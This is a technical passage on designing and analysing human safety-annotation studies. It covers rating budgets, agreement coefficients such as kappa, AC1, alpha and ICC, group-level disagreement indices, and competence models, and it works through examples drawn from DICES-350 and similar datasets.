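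Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". They compared accuracy against the majority vote with *total variation*, which measures how far a model's share of each answer is from the human share:

$$TV = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m} \left| P_{\text{model}}(m \mid i) - P_{\text{human}}(m \mid i) \right|$$

If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers call item *i* unsafe, the gap is 0.3 for "unsafe" and 0.3 for "safe", so the item contributes 0.6. Accuracy would count the item as a perfect match. The smallest budgets that detected a fairly large distortion were:

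| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 1,000 ratings, *K* = 1 | 500 ratings, *K* = 80 |
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 ratings, *K* = 1 | 1,000 ratings, *K* = 120 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 ratings, *K* = 2 | 1,000 ratings, *K* = 140 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise practitioners to collect more items to measure agreement with the majority, and more ratings per item, often more than ten, to capture the range of opinion. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the project divides them well.

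The evidence for collecting "more than ten" ratings per item is mixed. In one simulated comparison by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, with 2,500 ratings in total, total variation favoured the better model in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten, 82% with 100 and 87% with 250. Ten and 100 ratings per item therefore did worse than one, and 250 did only slightly better. Total variation also tended to have its narrowest confidence intervals with ten or fewer ratings per item.

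The simulations also differ from ordinary testing because each artificial model gives more answers per item as *K* rises, so the benefit doesn't come only from the extra human ratings. A classifier that always gives the same answer to a given item wouldn't gain from answering more times. Model B's faults are also random, whereas a real model might systematically ignore one group's view. The studies are good evidence that the best *K* depends on the measure, but weak evidence for any particular value.

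### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, an annotator who is strict about one reply is usually strict about the next, so 1,000 ratings from five people contain much less information about the public than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people.

Generalizability theory, a statistical framework that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* applies to AI evaluation, separates the sources of variation. If *R* annotators each give the same number of ratings, the uncertainty in the overall share of "unsafe" labels is approximately

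$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

The three numerators measure how much items differ, how much annotators differ in strictness, and everything else. Suppose that 40% of labels are "unsafe" and that the numerators are 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.1275. The second figure means that annotators' personal rates typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points. A project could collect its 1,000 ratings in several ways:

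| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 people each rate the same 200 items | 7.1 points |
| 40 people each rate the same 25 items | 6.5 points |
| 50 people each rate 20 of 200 items | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 people each rate one of 200 items | 2.4 points |

An analyst who treated all 1,000 ratings as independent would report an uncertainty of 1.5 points in every case. For the team of five, the real uncertainty is more than four times as large, and adding items hardly reduces it. The last two designs have five ratings per item, like the first, but use far more annotators. A project should therefore plan the total number of annotators separately from the number per item.

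Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of repeated annotators in real data. They used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between studies by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. Each item or person can appear more than once in a sample. They drew these samples in three ways:

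- *The same panel throughout.* Draw items, then draw one panel of annotators and use its ratings for every item. This requires data like DICES-350, where everyone rated everything.
- *A new panel for each item.* Draw items, then draw annotators separately for each one from the people who rated it. This ignores the fact that the same person rated other items.
- *Batches.* Draw groups of items that the same people rated, then draw items and annotators within each group. This suits the Stanford toxicity data, where the same annotators rated 20 comments at a time.

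They again compared a model that matches the human ratings with one that has random errors, this time in 30% of its answers:

| Data and measure | New panel for each item | Annotators kept together |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy: p-value at 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| DICES, average error in label shares: p-value at 1,000 ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Toxicity, accuracy: ratings needed | 500 | 2,500 |
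| Toxicity, average error in label shares: ratings needed | 500 | 1,000 |

Keeping annotators together made all these results less certain. On DICES, both p-values for accuracy are below 0.05 at 5,000 ratings, so a researcher would reach the same conclusion either way. The choice of method mattered more when the worse model had errors in only 20% of its answers. Ignoring repeated annotators made 25,000 ratings seem enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but with the same panel throughout, even 50,000 were too few.

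The fivefold increase on the toxicity data is a rough figure, because Pandita, Welty and colleagues tested budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings but nothing in between. The true ratio could be anywhere from about two to ten. The toxicity data also has only five annotators per comment, so a bootstrap sample with 40 ratings per comment just repeats those five people's answers. When the researchers cut DICES down to five annotators, its results came to resemble those for toxicity. The small numbers of ratings per item that seemed best for toxicity may therefore reflect how few annotators the dataset has.

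### When few ratings are enough

One rating per item is usually enough to rank classifiers by their agreement with the majority, or to estimate what share of all labels would be "unsafe", as long as the ratings come from many people. Two ratings per item are enough to estimate average disagreement. If a share *p* of people would call a reply unsafe, two random annotators disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 48% for a 60–40 split. Averaging over a large random sample of replies gives the overall disagreement rate, but two ratings provide very little information about any single reply.

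Few ratings also suffice where people nearly all agree, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* suggests moving effort from such items to those likely to divide people. A project could collect three ratings for every item and another 30 wherever the first three disagree. But if one person in five objects to a reply, the first three ratings will still agree about half the time, so a random selection of the unanimous items should get the extra ratings too.

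Each item needs many ratings when its label is the share of raters who hold a given opinion, or when researchers want to know what a particular group thinks of a particular reply. In the second case, the intervals above apply to each group separately. If forty ratings are divided equally among four groups, each group has ten, and the interval for a group that splits six to four is 31 to 83%.

Although their paper is titled "Don't Label Twice", Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels for each item in a small sample, to find ambiguities in the task and see how annotators' identities affect their answers. For example, 20 people could rate the same 50 replies, which uses 1,000 ratings. The developer can then estimate the three sources of variation and calculate how many items and annotators the main study needs. If the annotators agree about fraud but split over sedating pets,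 the fraud items need only one or two ratings each. The developer can spend the rest of the budget on the pet items, after checking that the instructions didn't cause the split.

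## Measuring agreement and differences between groups

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) cites a 1988 survey that compared 43 measures of agreement, and statisticians have added more since. A labelling project needs only a few but must choose them carefully, because two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same labels.

### Two annotators and two labels

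*Percentage agreement* is the share of items with matching labels. It doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it suits a first look at the data or use alongside another measure. With three or more annotators, readers also need to know how the project counted agreement. If two people call a reply unsafe and one calls it safe, the item scores zero when the project requires everyone to agree, but one third when it averages over pairs of annotators.

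*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement *P<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement *P<sub>e</sub>* that two annotators would reach if each labelled at random but kept to their own usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\, p_{2c}$$

Here *p<sub>1c</sub>* is the share of items to which annotator 1 gives label *c*. Kappa suits two people who label the same items with unordered categories. It depends heavily on how common each label is, as two samples of 100 replies show:

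| | Both say unsafe | Both say safe | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 45 | 45 | 10 (5 each way) | 90% | 0.80 |
| Rare-harm sample | 0 | 90 | 10 (5 each way) | 90% | −0.05 |

In the balanced sample, each annotator marks 50 replies unsafe. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the rare-harm sample, each annotator marks only five replies unsafe. Chance agreement rises to 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, which is slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is just below zero.

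### What kappa means when harm is rare

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that skewed labels, which are common in safety evaluation, can deflate kappa even when judges usually agree, so it also reports raw agreement. That is sensible, but the low kappa in the rare-harm sample also reflects real disagreement. The annotators never agreed that a reply was unsafe, which the 90% agreement doesn't show.

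Suppose that two annotators each label 95% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.81 on a test set that is half unsafe, but 0.14 on a log in which 1% of replies are unsafe. The annotators are equally accurate on both, so kappa is a poor guide to their ability here, but its fall does reflect that their "unsafe" labels are much less trustworthy on the log. Among 10,000 replies from the log, each annotator would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of the "unsafe" labels would be mistakes.

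Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With *Q* categories and *π<sub>q</sub>* as the overall share of label *q*,

$$P_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_q \pi_q(1-\pi_q)$$

For the rare-harm sample, this gives a chance agreement of 0.095 and an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 is lower for the balanced sample, at 0.80, even though the annotators of the rare-harm sample never agreed that a reply was unsafe. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 because it is less sensitive to prevalence, but cautions that its values are not comparable with kappa's, so the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial agreement", don't apply to AC1.

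Checking each label separately is more informative, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises for a related version of kappa. The simplest check is the share of one annotator's "unsafe" labels that the other matched, which is 45 of 50 in the balanced sample and none of five in the rare-harm sample.

Five labels are still very few. If the annotators had agreed on two unsafe replies and 88 safe ones, with the same ten splits, kappa would have been 0.23 instead of −0.05. A project that screens for rare harms should therefore test its annotators on a set to which it has added likely violations. It can report kappa for that set alongside the share of each label, but it should not present the figure as the reliability of labels on ordinary traffic.

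### More annotators, missing labels and scales

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to several annotators. If *n* people label item *i* and *n<sub>ic</sub>* of them choose label *c*, the share of pairs that agree is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

A four-to-one split gives 0.6. *P<sub>o</sub>* is the average over all items, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is calculated from the pooled share of each label. The formula requires the same number of annotators for every item, but they need not be the same people.

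*Krippendorff's alpha* copes with missing labels and can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average distance between labels paired at random across the dataset. For "safe" and "unsafe" labels, the distance is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. For a harm scale, a common choice is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

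The choice of distance can matter more to alpha than the number of exact matches. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, pairs of coders counted the results relevant to each thesis's main hypothesis. Their counts matched 45.8% of the time, yet alpha was 0.68, presumably because most of the differences were small. On the yes/no question of whether a thesis reported an effect size, they matched 83% of the time, but alpha was slightly lower, at 0.66.

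Alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical when two people label every item with unordered categories, although James (2026) states in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that they are equal. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels, while kappa uses each annotator's own rates. If one annotator marks 40 of 100 replies unsafe and the other marks those 40 and 20 more, kappa is 0.62 and alpha is 0.60.

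For numerical ratings, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) divides the variation between items by all the variation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

It assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large. For the average of *k* annotators, the last two terms in the denominator are divided by *k*, which is why the psychiatrists' averages looked more reliable than their individual scores. A "consistency" version leaves out the annotator term, so it ignores differences in how strict the annotators are.

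Suppose one annotator rates four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for harm, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Unweighted kappa is −0.23 because no ratings match. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77, and the ICC for consistency is 1. A developer who blocks every reply rated 4 or more should look at absolute agreement, because the two sets of ratings would block different replies. A developer who only wants to rank replies from mild to severe can use consistency.

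Calculating more than one coefficient is worthwhile, if only to catch errors. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, with about five workers per conversation. A simple ICC, which does not estimate each annotator's strictness separately, was exactly 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. A model that did estimate it separately gave values from 0.12 to 0.30.

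Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness had hidden the agreement. However, their second formula still includes strictness in the denominator, so the two methods should give similar answers when annotators are assigned at random. Both gave 0.22 for the remaining quality. Alpha, which differences in strictness also lower, ranged from 0.14 to 0.28. The seventeen exact zeros look more like a failure of the software to fit the simple model than an effect of strictness.

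### How divided one item is

All these coefficients describe a set of items. To find the replies that divide people, a project can calculate the *entropy* of each item's labels, where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of annotators who chose answer *m*:

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

With two options, entropy is 0 for a unanimous item, 0.47 for a 90–10 split, 0.97 for 60–40 and 1 for an even split. Entropy ignores the order of the answers, so it suits categories but not scales. It is 1 if half the annotators rate a reply 2 and half rate it 3, and also 1 if half rate it 1 and half rate it 5. *Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean rating, is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second.

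Neither measure corrects for chance, and both tend to be too low when an item has few ratings. They are best for deciding which items to read first.

### Agreement within and between groups

An item can be divided because everybody finds it hard, or because two groups each have a settled view. To distinguish these cases, researchers compare agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary. Wong and colleagues supplied the cross-group measure, *cross-replication reliability*:

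$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{D_o(X,Y)}{D_e(X,Y)}$$

It resembles alpha, except that every pair consists of one label from group *X* and one from group *Y*. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide reliability within a group by its reliability with everyone else to get the *group association index*:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{reliability within the group}}{\text{reliability between the group and the rest}}$$

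An index of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with each other.

Suppose six city dwellers and four farmers label eight replies about animals. Every city dweller calls replies 1 to 4 unsafe, and every farmer calls replies 2 to 5 unsafe. Reply 1 suggests shutting a barking dog in a barn overnight, which only the city dwellers mind. Reply 5 suggests letting the dog run loose near sheep, which only the farmers mind.

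Reliability within each group is 1. People from different groups disagree on two of the eight replies, or 25%. Each group flags half the replies, so chance disagreement is 50%, and cross-group reliability is 1 − 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. The index is 1/0.5 = 2 for both groups.

A majority vote among the ten annotators reproduces the city dwellers' labels exactly. It labels reply 5 "safe", although every farmer objected to it, and reply 1 "unsafe", although no farmer did. Alpha for all ten annotators is 0.74, so a team that required 0.67 would accept the labels without learning that the city dwellers had outvoted every farmer on two replies.

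The index also does not distinguish between groups that disagree about which replies are worst and groups that differ only in strictness. Suppose the farmers had objected only to replies 1 and 2. They would share the city dwellers' view of which replies are worst and simply be more lenient, but cross-group reliability would again be 0.5 and the index 2. In the model that Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues use, a person first perceives how severe an item is and then converts that perception into a score, and groups can differ at either step. Researchers who find a high index should therefore list the items that each group alone flagged. If only one group flagged items that the other did not, a difference in strictness may explain the result.

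Real groups can also have high agreement among their own members but little with each other. Wong and colleagues analysed four million judgements of facial expressions from three cities. For "contentment", reliability was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. Measuring reliability within either city alone would not have revealed that the labels depended on where the annotators lived.

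### The index on safety labels

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to the 104 annotators in DICES-350. Four of the groups with notable results were:

| Group | People | Within group | With everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

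An index below 1 means that a group's members agree with outsiders more than with one another, so the Asian women in this sample do not have a shared outlook.

The ranking of groups by agreement depends on the measure. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared five racial groups, White annotators ranked first by the average share of people who chose each conversation's most popular answer (74%), but tied for last on alpha (0.145). White men in particular chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", and people who give the same answer most of the time will often match by chance. The prevalence problem therefore also affects comparisons between groups.

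The index is the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with everyone else, so readers need both figures to interpret it. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a higher index for Black annotators than for White annotators in DIVE (1.12 against 1.06). Black annotators agreed slightly less among themselves than White annotators did, but their index is higher because they also agreed less with everyone else. Rastogi and colleagues describe the two parts of the ratio the wrong way round.

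A ratio also becomes erratic when its denominator is small. In D3CODE, the international dataset on offensive language, people over 50 from the region that Prabhakaran and colleagues call the Sinosphere had an index of 2.2, which is 0.137 divided by 0.061. Both figures indicate very little agreement. Annotators who identified as neither men nor women had an index of 2.17, but only 41 of the 4,309 annotators were in this group.

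Prabhakaran and colleagues use the highest index on each demographic dimension to measure how much that dimension matters for recruitment. The highest of many noisy figures tends to come from a small group, so a project should confirm such a result with more people from that group before reorganising recruitment around it.

### CrowdTruth's quality scores

CrowdTruth, Aroyo and Welty's method for keeping disagreement, doesn't need demographic information. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores the quality of items, workers and answer options separately, to avoid confusing careless workers with ambiguous items.

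The method turns each worker's answers to an item into a list of ones and zeros and measures how similar two lists are. With a single choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the similarity *s<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if workers *i* and *j* agree and 0 if they don't. The quality of item *u* is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the workers' own quality *W*:

$$Q_u = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} s_{ij}(u)\, W_i W_j}{\sum_{i \ne j} W_i W_j}$$

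A worker's quality is their average similarity to each other worker multiplied by their average similarity to everybody else's combined answers. Both averages give more weight to clear items. An answer option scores well if, when one worker chooses it, others are likely to choose it too, and these scores also act as weights. Because every score depends on the others, the calculation starts with all of them at 1 and repeats until the scores stabilize.

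For the eight replies about animals, the city dwellers get a quality score of about 0.91 and the farmers about 0.84. The weighted share of people who call reply 5 unsafe falls from 40% to 38%. This drop is small because the method rates replies 1 and 5 as unclear and gives them less weight when scoring the workers. But the farmers get lower quality scores even though they are perfectly consistent. A project that dropped everyone below 0.85 would remove all four farmers and nobody else.

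Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement with individual workers can help identify "communities of thought". A worker's average agreement with all the others can't do this. If a farmer agrees completely with three people and partially with six, the average combines both levels of agreement into one number. A table of agreement between every pair of workers would show the two groups, and a project should check one before removing anyone for low quality.

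### Testing whether a group difference is real

Dividing annotators into groups in any way will produce some difference between the groups. Common significance tests are unsuitable for judging that difference because they treat one person's many ratings as independent.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a *permutation test* instead. They keep each annotator's ratings together, shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, and recalculate the index. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value at least as extreme as the real one. If 1% of the shuffles do, the p-value is 0.01.

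Their p-value counts only shuffles beyond the observed value on whichever side that value falls. When there is no real effect, it will be below 0.05 about 10% of the time, so anyone who adopts the method should double the p-value.

Testing many groups creates more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. This protects against even one false alarm but misses many real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a project reports. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

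$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\, q$$

where *q* is the tolerated share, often 5%. It then accepts every result up to that rank. If the smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, and the rest are large, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075. The procedure accepts two results, while Bonferroni would accept one.

In DICES-350, six of the 20 groups had a significant index before correction, when two would be expected by chance under the generous p-value. Only the result for White men remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and it is based on nine people. The researchers also calculated seven measures for each group, and choosing among them afterwards gives many more chances to find a significant result. A project should name its main measure and the groups of interest before looking at the labels.

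### Multilevel models

A permutation test can show that a group stands out, but not how much stricter its members are after accounting for age, education and the items. A *multilevel model* estimates this by including a separate term for each annotator and each item, as Homan and colleagues did with DICES.

The DICES ratings have three levels, safe (0), unsure (1) and unsafe (2), so the model places them on a hidden continuous scale with two cut-points:

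$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta_{ij})$$

Here *η<sub>ij</sub>* is the sum of the effects of annotator *i*, conversation *j* and the annotator's demographics, *τ<sub>k</sub>* is a cut-point, and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The model treats "unsure" as a rating between "safe" and "unsafe", which is questionable when an annotator chose it because they didn't understand the conversation.

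Homan and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are. For the difference between men and women, it gave an 89% probability that the difference is in the estimated direction, 83% that it is big enough to matter in practice, and 38% that it is large. These figures are more useful for planning recruitment than knowing only whether the difference is statistically significant.

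The model detects only the effects that the analyst includes. The city dwellers and the farmers each flagged four replies, so a model with one overall effect for being a farmer would estimate that effect at zero. To detect the dispute over the barn and the sheep, it would need a separate farmer effect for each reply, an option Homan and colleagues describe. If the farmers had flagged only replies 1 and 2, the overall effect would capture the difference in strictness. The group association index was 2 in both cases, so the two methods complement each other.

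Analysts should fit two models to the same ratings before comparing their predictive scores. The score Homan and colleagues used is a sum over all the ratings, so it moves closer to zero when there are fewer of them. It rose from −56,412 to −47,374, an apparent improvement of 16%, when they added demographics to a model that had only annotators and conversations. But 44 of the 252 annotators (17%) had not reported their race, and software usually drops such people from a model that includes race. Much of the improvement may therefore come from missing data.

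### Whether to keep a pass mark

Many researchers still judge agreement by fixed thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong, and Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions is about 0.67. Wong and colleagues argue that such thresholds suit a few trained people working from detailed guidelines, but are unreasonable for diverse crowds judging subjective matters. They note that reliability in judgements of toxic comments usually lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

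A fixed limit can also reject labels that are good enough for their purpose. DIVE's overall reliability of 0.24 describes single ratings. By the usual formula for averages, the mean of about 32 ratings per image would have a reliability of about 0.91, so another panel recruited in the same way should rank the images similarly. James notes that Wong and Paritosh introduced a measure of the reliability of combined ratings in 2022, and that figures for single annotators often underestimate how stable those ratings are. The eight replies about animals show the opposite failure, since they pass at 0.74 even though the majority outvoted a unanimous minority.

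A minimum alpha is easiest to justify when everyone should be applying the same rule. In *Inter-rater reliability assessment for the new-born screening quality assurance*, the first test of how staff classified the quality of dried blood spots gave an alpha of 0.59. The laboratory had to look for and correct the causes of any value below 0.80. Similarly, the alpha of 0.66 for effect sizes in psychology theses was mainly due to coders disagreeing about whether a correlation counts as an effect size, which a sentence in the coding manual could settle.

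Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the people running a project to describe a poor agreement figure as a diversity of perspectives. Wong and colleagues criticize fixed limits, but they are also alarmed that many machine-learning researchers have stopped reporting reliability at all. They give ImageNet, one of the most cited image datasets, as an example.

A safety project can keep the limit for prescriptive annotation and drop it for descriptive annotation. For the latter, Wong and colleagues offer a more suitable test, which is to have a second panel label some of the same items and calculate

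$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X \cdot \text{IRR}_Y}}$$

where IRR is the reliability within each panel. A value near 1 means that the panels differ from each other no more than their own members do. For "awe" in the facial expressions data, reliability was only 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, and 0.08 between them, but the normalised value was 0.69. People in each city disagreed a great deal about awe, yet the two cities' average judgements were fairly similar.

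If a project recruits both panels in the same way, a low normalised value suggests that its results depend on which annotators happened to take part. If the second panel consists of people who know the policy well, much higher agreement within the crowd than within that panel is also suspicious. Wong and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers may have copied each other, or that the guidelines may have oversimplified the task.

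## Finding out why annotators disagree

A second panel can show that a disagreement would probably recur, but agreement figures can't show what caused it. Suppose the user asks what to put in the neighbour's dog's food, and the chatbot changes the subject to how much dogs enjoy the beach. Twelve annotators label this reply, D, safe and eight label it unsafe. The eight may have judged the user's question instead of the reply, read the policy as requiring a refusal, or thought it wrong for a chatbot to let a plan to harm the dog pass without comment.

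A project can usually narrow this down by running a few tests on a sample of disputed items:

| Test | Mistake | Unclear rule | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the annotator label the item again two weeks later | A slip usually disappears, but a misunderstanding of the task remains | The label often changes | The label usually stays the same |
| Ask which text they judged and which rule they applied | They name the wrong text or the wrong rule | They name the right rule but read it differently from others | They read the rule as others do but weigh the harm differently |
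| Add a sentence to the rule that covers the case | Nothing changes until somebody corrects the mistake | Most annotators now agree | Labels may converge, but personal opinions don't |
| *Remedy* | Correct the label, retrain the annotator or fix the form | Rewrite the rule | Decide whose view to record, or record several |

It makes sense to look for mistakes first, because a team that doesn't may rewrite a good rule. None of the tests is conclusive, though, and questioning every annotator about every item would cost too much.

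### Inferring an annotator's rules

Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from the labels that the annotator has already given. They call the result an *annotator policy model* and build it in four steps:

1. *List the concepts.* The language model GPT-4o picked out words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". For DICES-350 they made a new list that also covers what each party does, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject".
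2. *Mark which concepts each text contains.* Software turns every text into a row of ones and zeros. The concepts should be plain facts about the text, so that any judgement comes from the annotator.
3. *Fit a simple model to each annotator's labels.* One version adds up a weight for each concept. Another learns rules of the form "unsafe if (X and Y) or Z". Both assume that a text is safe unless something in it counts against it.
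4. *Compare two annotators.* The researchers list the rules that one annotator's model has and the other's lacks.

For the replies about the dog, the method might learn these rules for three annotators:

| | Unsafe if... | A (names a drug) | B (refuses) | D (changes the subject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | the chatbot names a drug | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Ben | the chatbot names a drug, or the user asks how to sedate an animal and the chatbot changes the subject | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
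| Cleo | the user asks how to sedate an animal | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Ben's extra rule shows exactly where he and Ana disagree. Cleo's only rule is about the user, so she has probably misunderstood what she should judge.

Concepts can only count against a text, so the method can't directly represent an annotator who passes reply A because it recommends a vet. The list would need a separate concept such as "names a drug without a warning".

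Oesterling and colleagues tested the method with five language models as annotators. The learned rules predicted 71 to 83% of the models' labels on new BeaverTails texts and 76 to 80% on a second dataset. But accuracy can hide many misses, and for one model the rules caught only 47% of the BeaverTails replies it had marked unsafe. The researchers also told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. Comparing the rules learned from each run revealed this difference. Finally, they had a model edit unsafe texts to remove whatever made them unsafe under the learned rules. The annotating models' new labels matched the prediction in most cases, so the rules had often identified something that affected the label. Sometimes the editing model only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

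### What the rules showed in DICES

The researchers then fitted rules to each human annotator's labels in DICES-350 and compared these with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They describe three patterns, all involving replies that the experts had labelled safe.

Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues class this as operational failure, because the task was to judge the reply. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can keep the conversation going. The researchers class the last two patterns as policy ambiguity, because the policy was unclear about how to treat these replies.

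All three classifications are open to doubt. A rule that mentions only the user may still reflect a judgement of the reply. The chatbot in DICES was often friendly and non-committal, and an annotator may think that a friendly answer to a racist remark condones it. A project could test for this by showing the annotator the same remark followed by a flat refusal, since an annotator who still answers "unsafe" is judging the user.

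Ambiguity and pluralism are hard to separate in the disagreement over changing the subject. The policy did not cover this, so annotators had to interpret it, but those who objected seem to have done so because they believe that silence amounts to acceptance. Adding a sentence to the policy would settle the label without changing that belief, so the vague wording may have hidden a difference in values.

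The dispute over follow-up questions may come from different predictions rather than from the wording or from different values. Two annotators can agree that prolonging a harmful conversation is bad but disagree about whether a follow-up question will prolong it. The developer could check its logs to see whether such questions do prolong these conversations. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not whether the cause is their values, their assessment of risk or their experience.

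The three patterns also leave most of the gap between the crowd and the experts unexplained, because when the two groups disagreed, the crowd's majority was usually more lenient.

To study value pluralism, the researchers fitted rules to each demographic group's majority vote. Millennials objected when the chatbot responded to a user's argument that the Earth is flat by kindly steering the conversation to Mount Everest, while older annotators were more likely to accept this. College-educated annotators objected to a reply suggesting tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while those with less education did not. Majority votes exaggerate such contrasts, since groups that split 51–49 and 49–51 get opposite labels. With only 350 conversations and a long list of concepts, different rules can fit the same labels about equally well. A project that applies the method to groups should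 run a permutation test to see how many "unique" rules appear by chance.

### Models that estimate competence

An older family of methods also learns about annotators from their labels, but assumes that every item has one correct answer. Dawid and Skene published the first of these methods in 1979. It starts from something like a majority vote, then estimates how often each annotator recognises unsafe items and how often they recognise safe ones. It uses these rates to recalculate the most probable label for each item, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

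MACE (multi-annotator competence estimation), from 2013, describes careless annotators more explicitly. On each item, annotator *j* gives the true label with probability *θ<sub>j</sub>*, their competence. Otherwise they ignore the item and answer from habit, choosing label *a* with probability *ξ<sub>j</sub>(a)*. If the true label is *t*,

$$P(\text{label } a \mid t) = \theta_j \, \mathbf{1}[a = t] + (1-\theta_j)\, \xi_j(a)$$

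where **1**[*a* = *t*] is 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

These methods work well when there is one correct answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom deliberately gave wrong answers. With five labels per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, and majority vote recovered 87.3%. When mediocre annotators replaced those two, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

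The same assumption causes problems when a minority has a settled view. In the previous section's example, six city dwellers called replies 1 to 4 of eight unsafe, and four farmers called replies 2 to 5 unsafe. Both methods will treat the city dwellers' labels as the truth, because that explains the most votes. The city dwellers then appear to have made no mistakes, while the farmers appear to have missed one unsafe reply in four and wrongly flagged one safe reply in four.

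MACE can only treat those errors as inattention. Leaving aside its starting assumptions about typical annotators, the best fit for a farmer is a competence of *θ* = 0.5 with habitual answers split evenly. This gives the true label with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which matches the farmers' record. Under this fit, each farmer ignores half the replies and labels them by coin toss, although all four gave identical answers to every reply. A project that removed everyone with a competence below 0.6 would lose all the farmers. More ratings from the same population would only make these estimates more certain.

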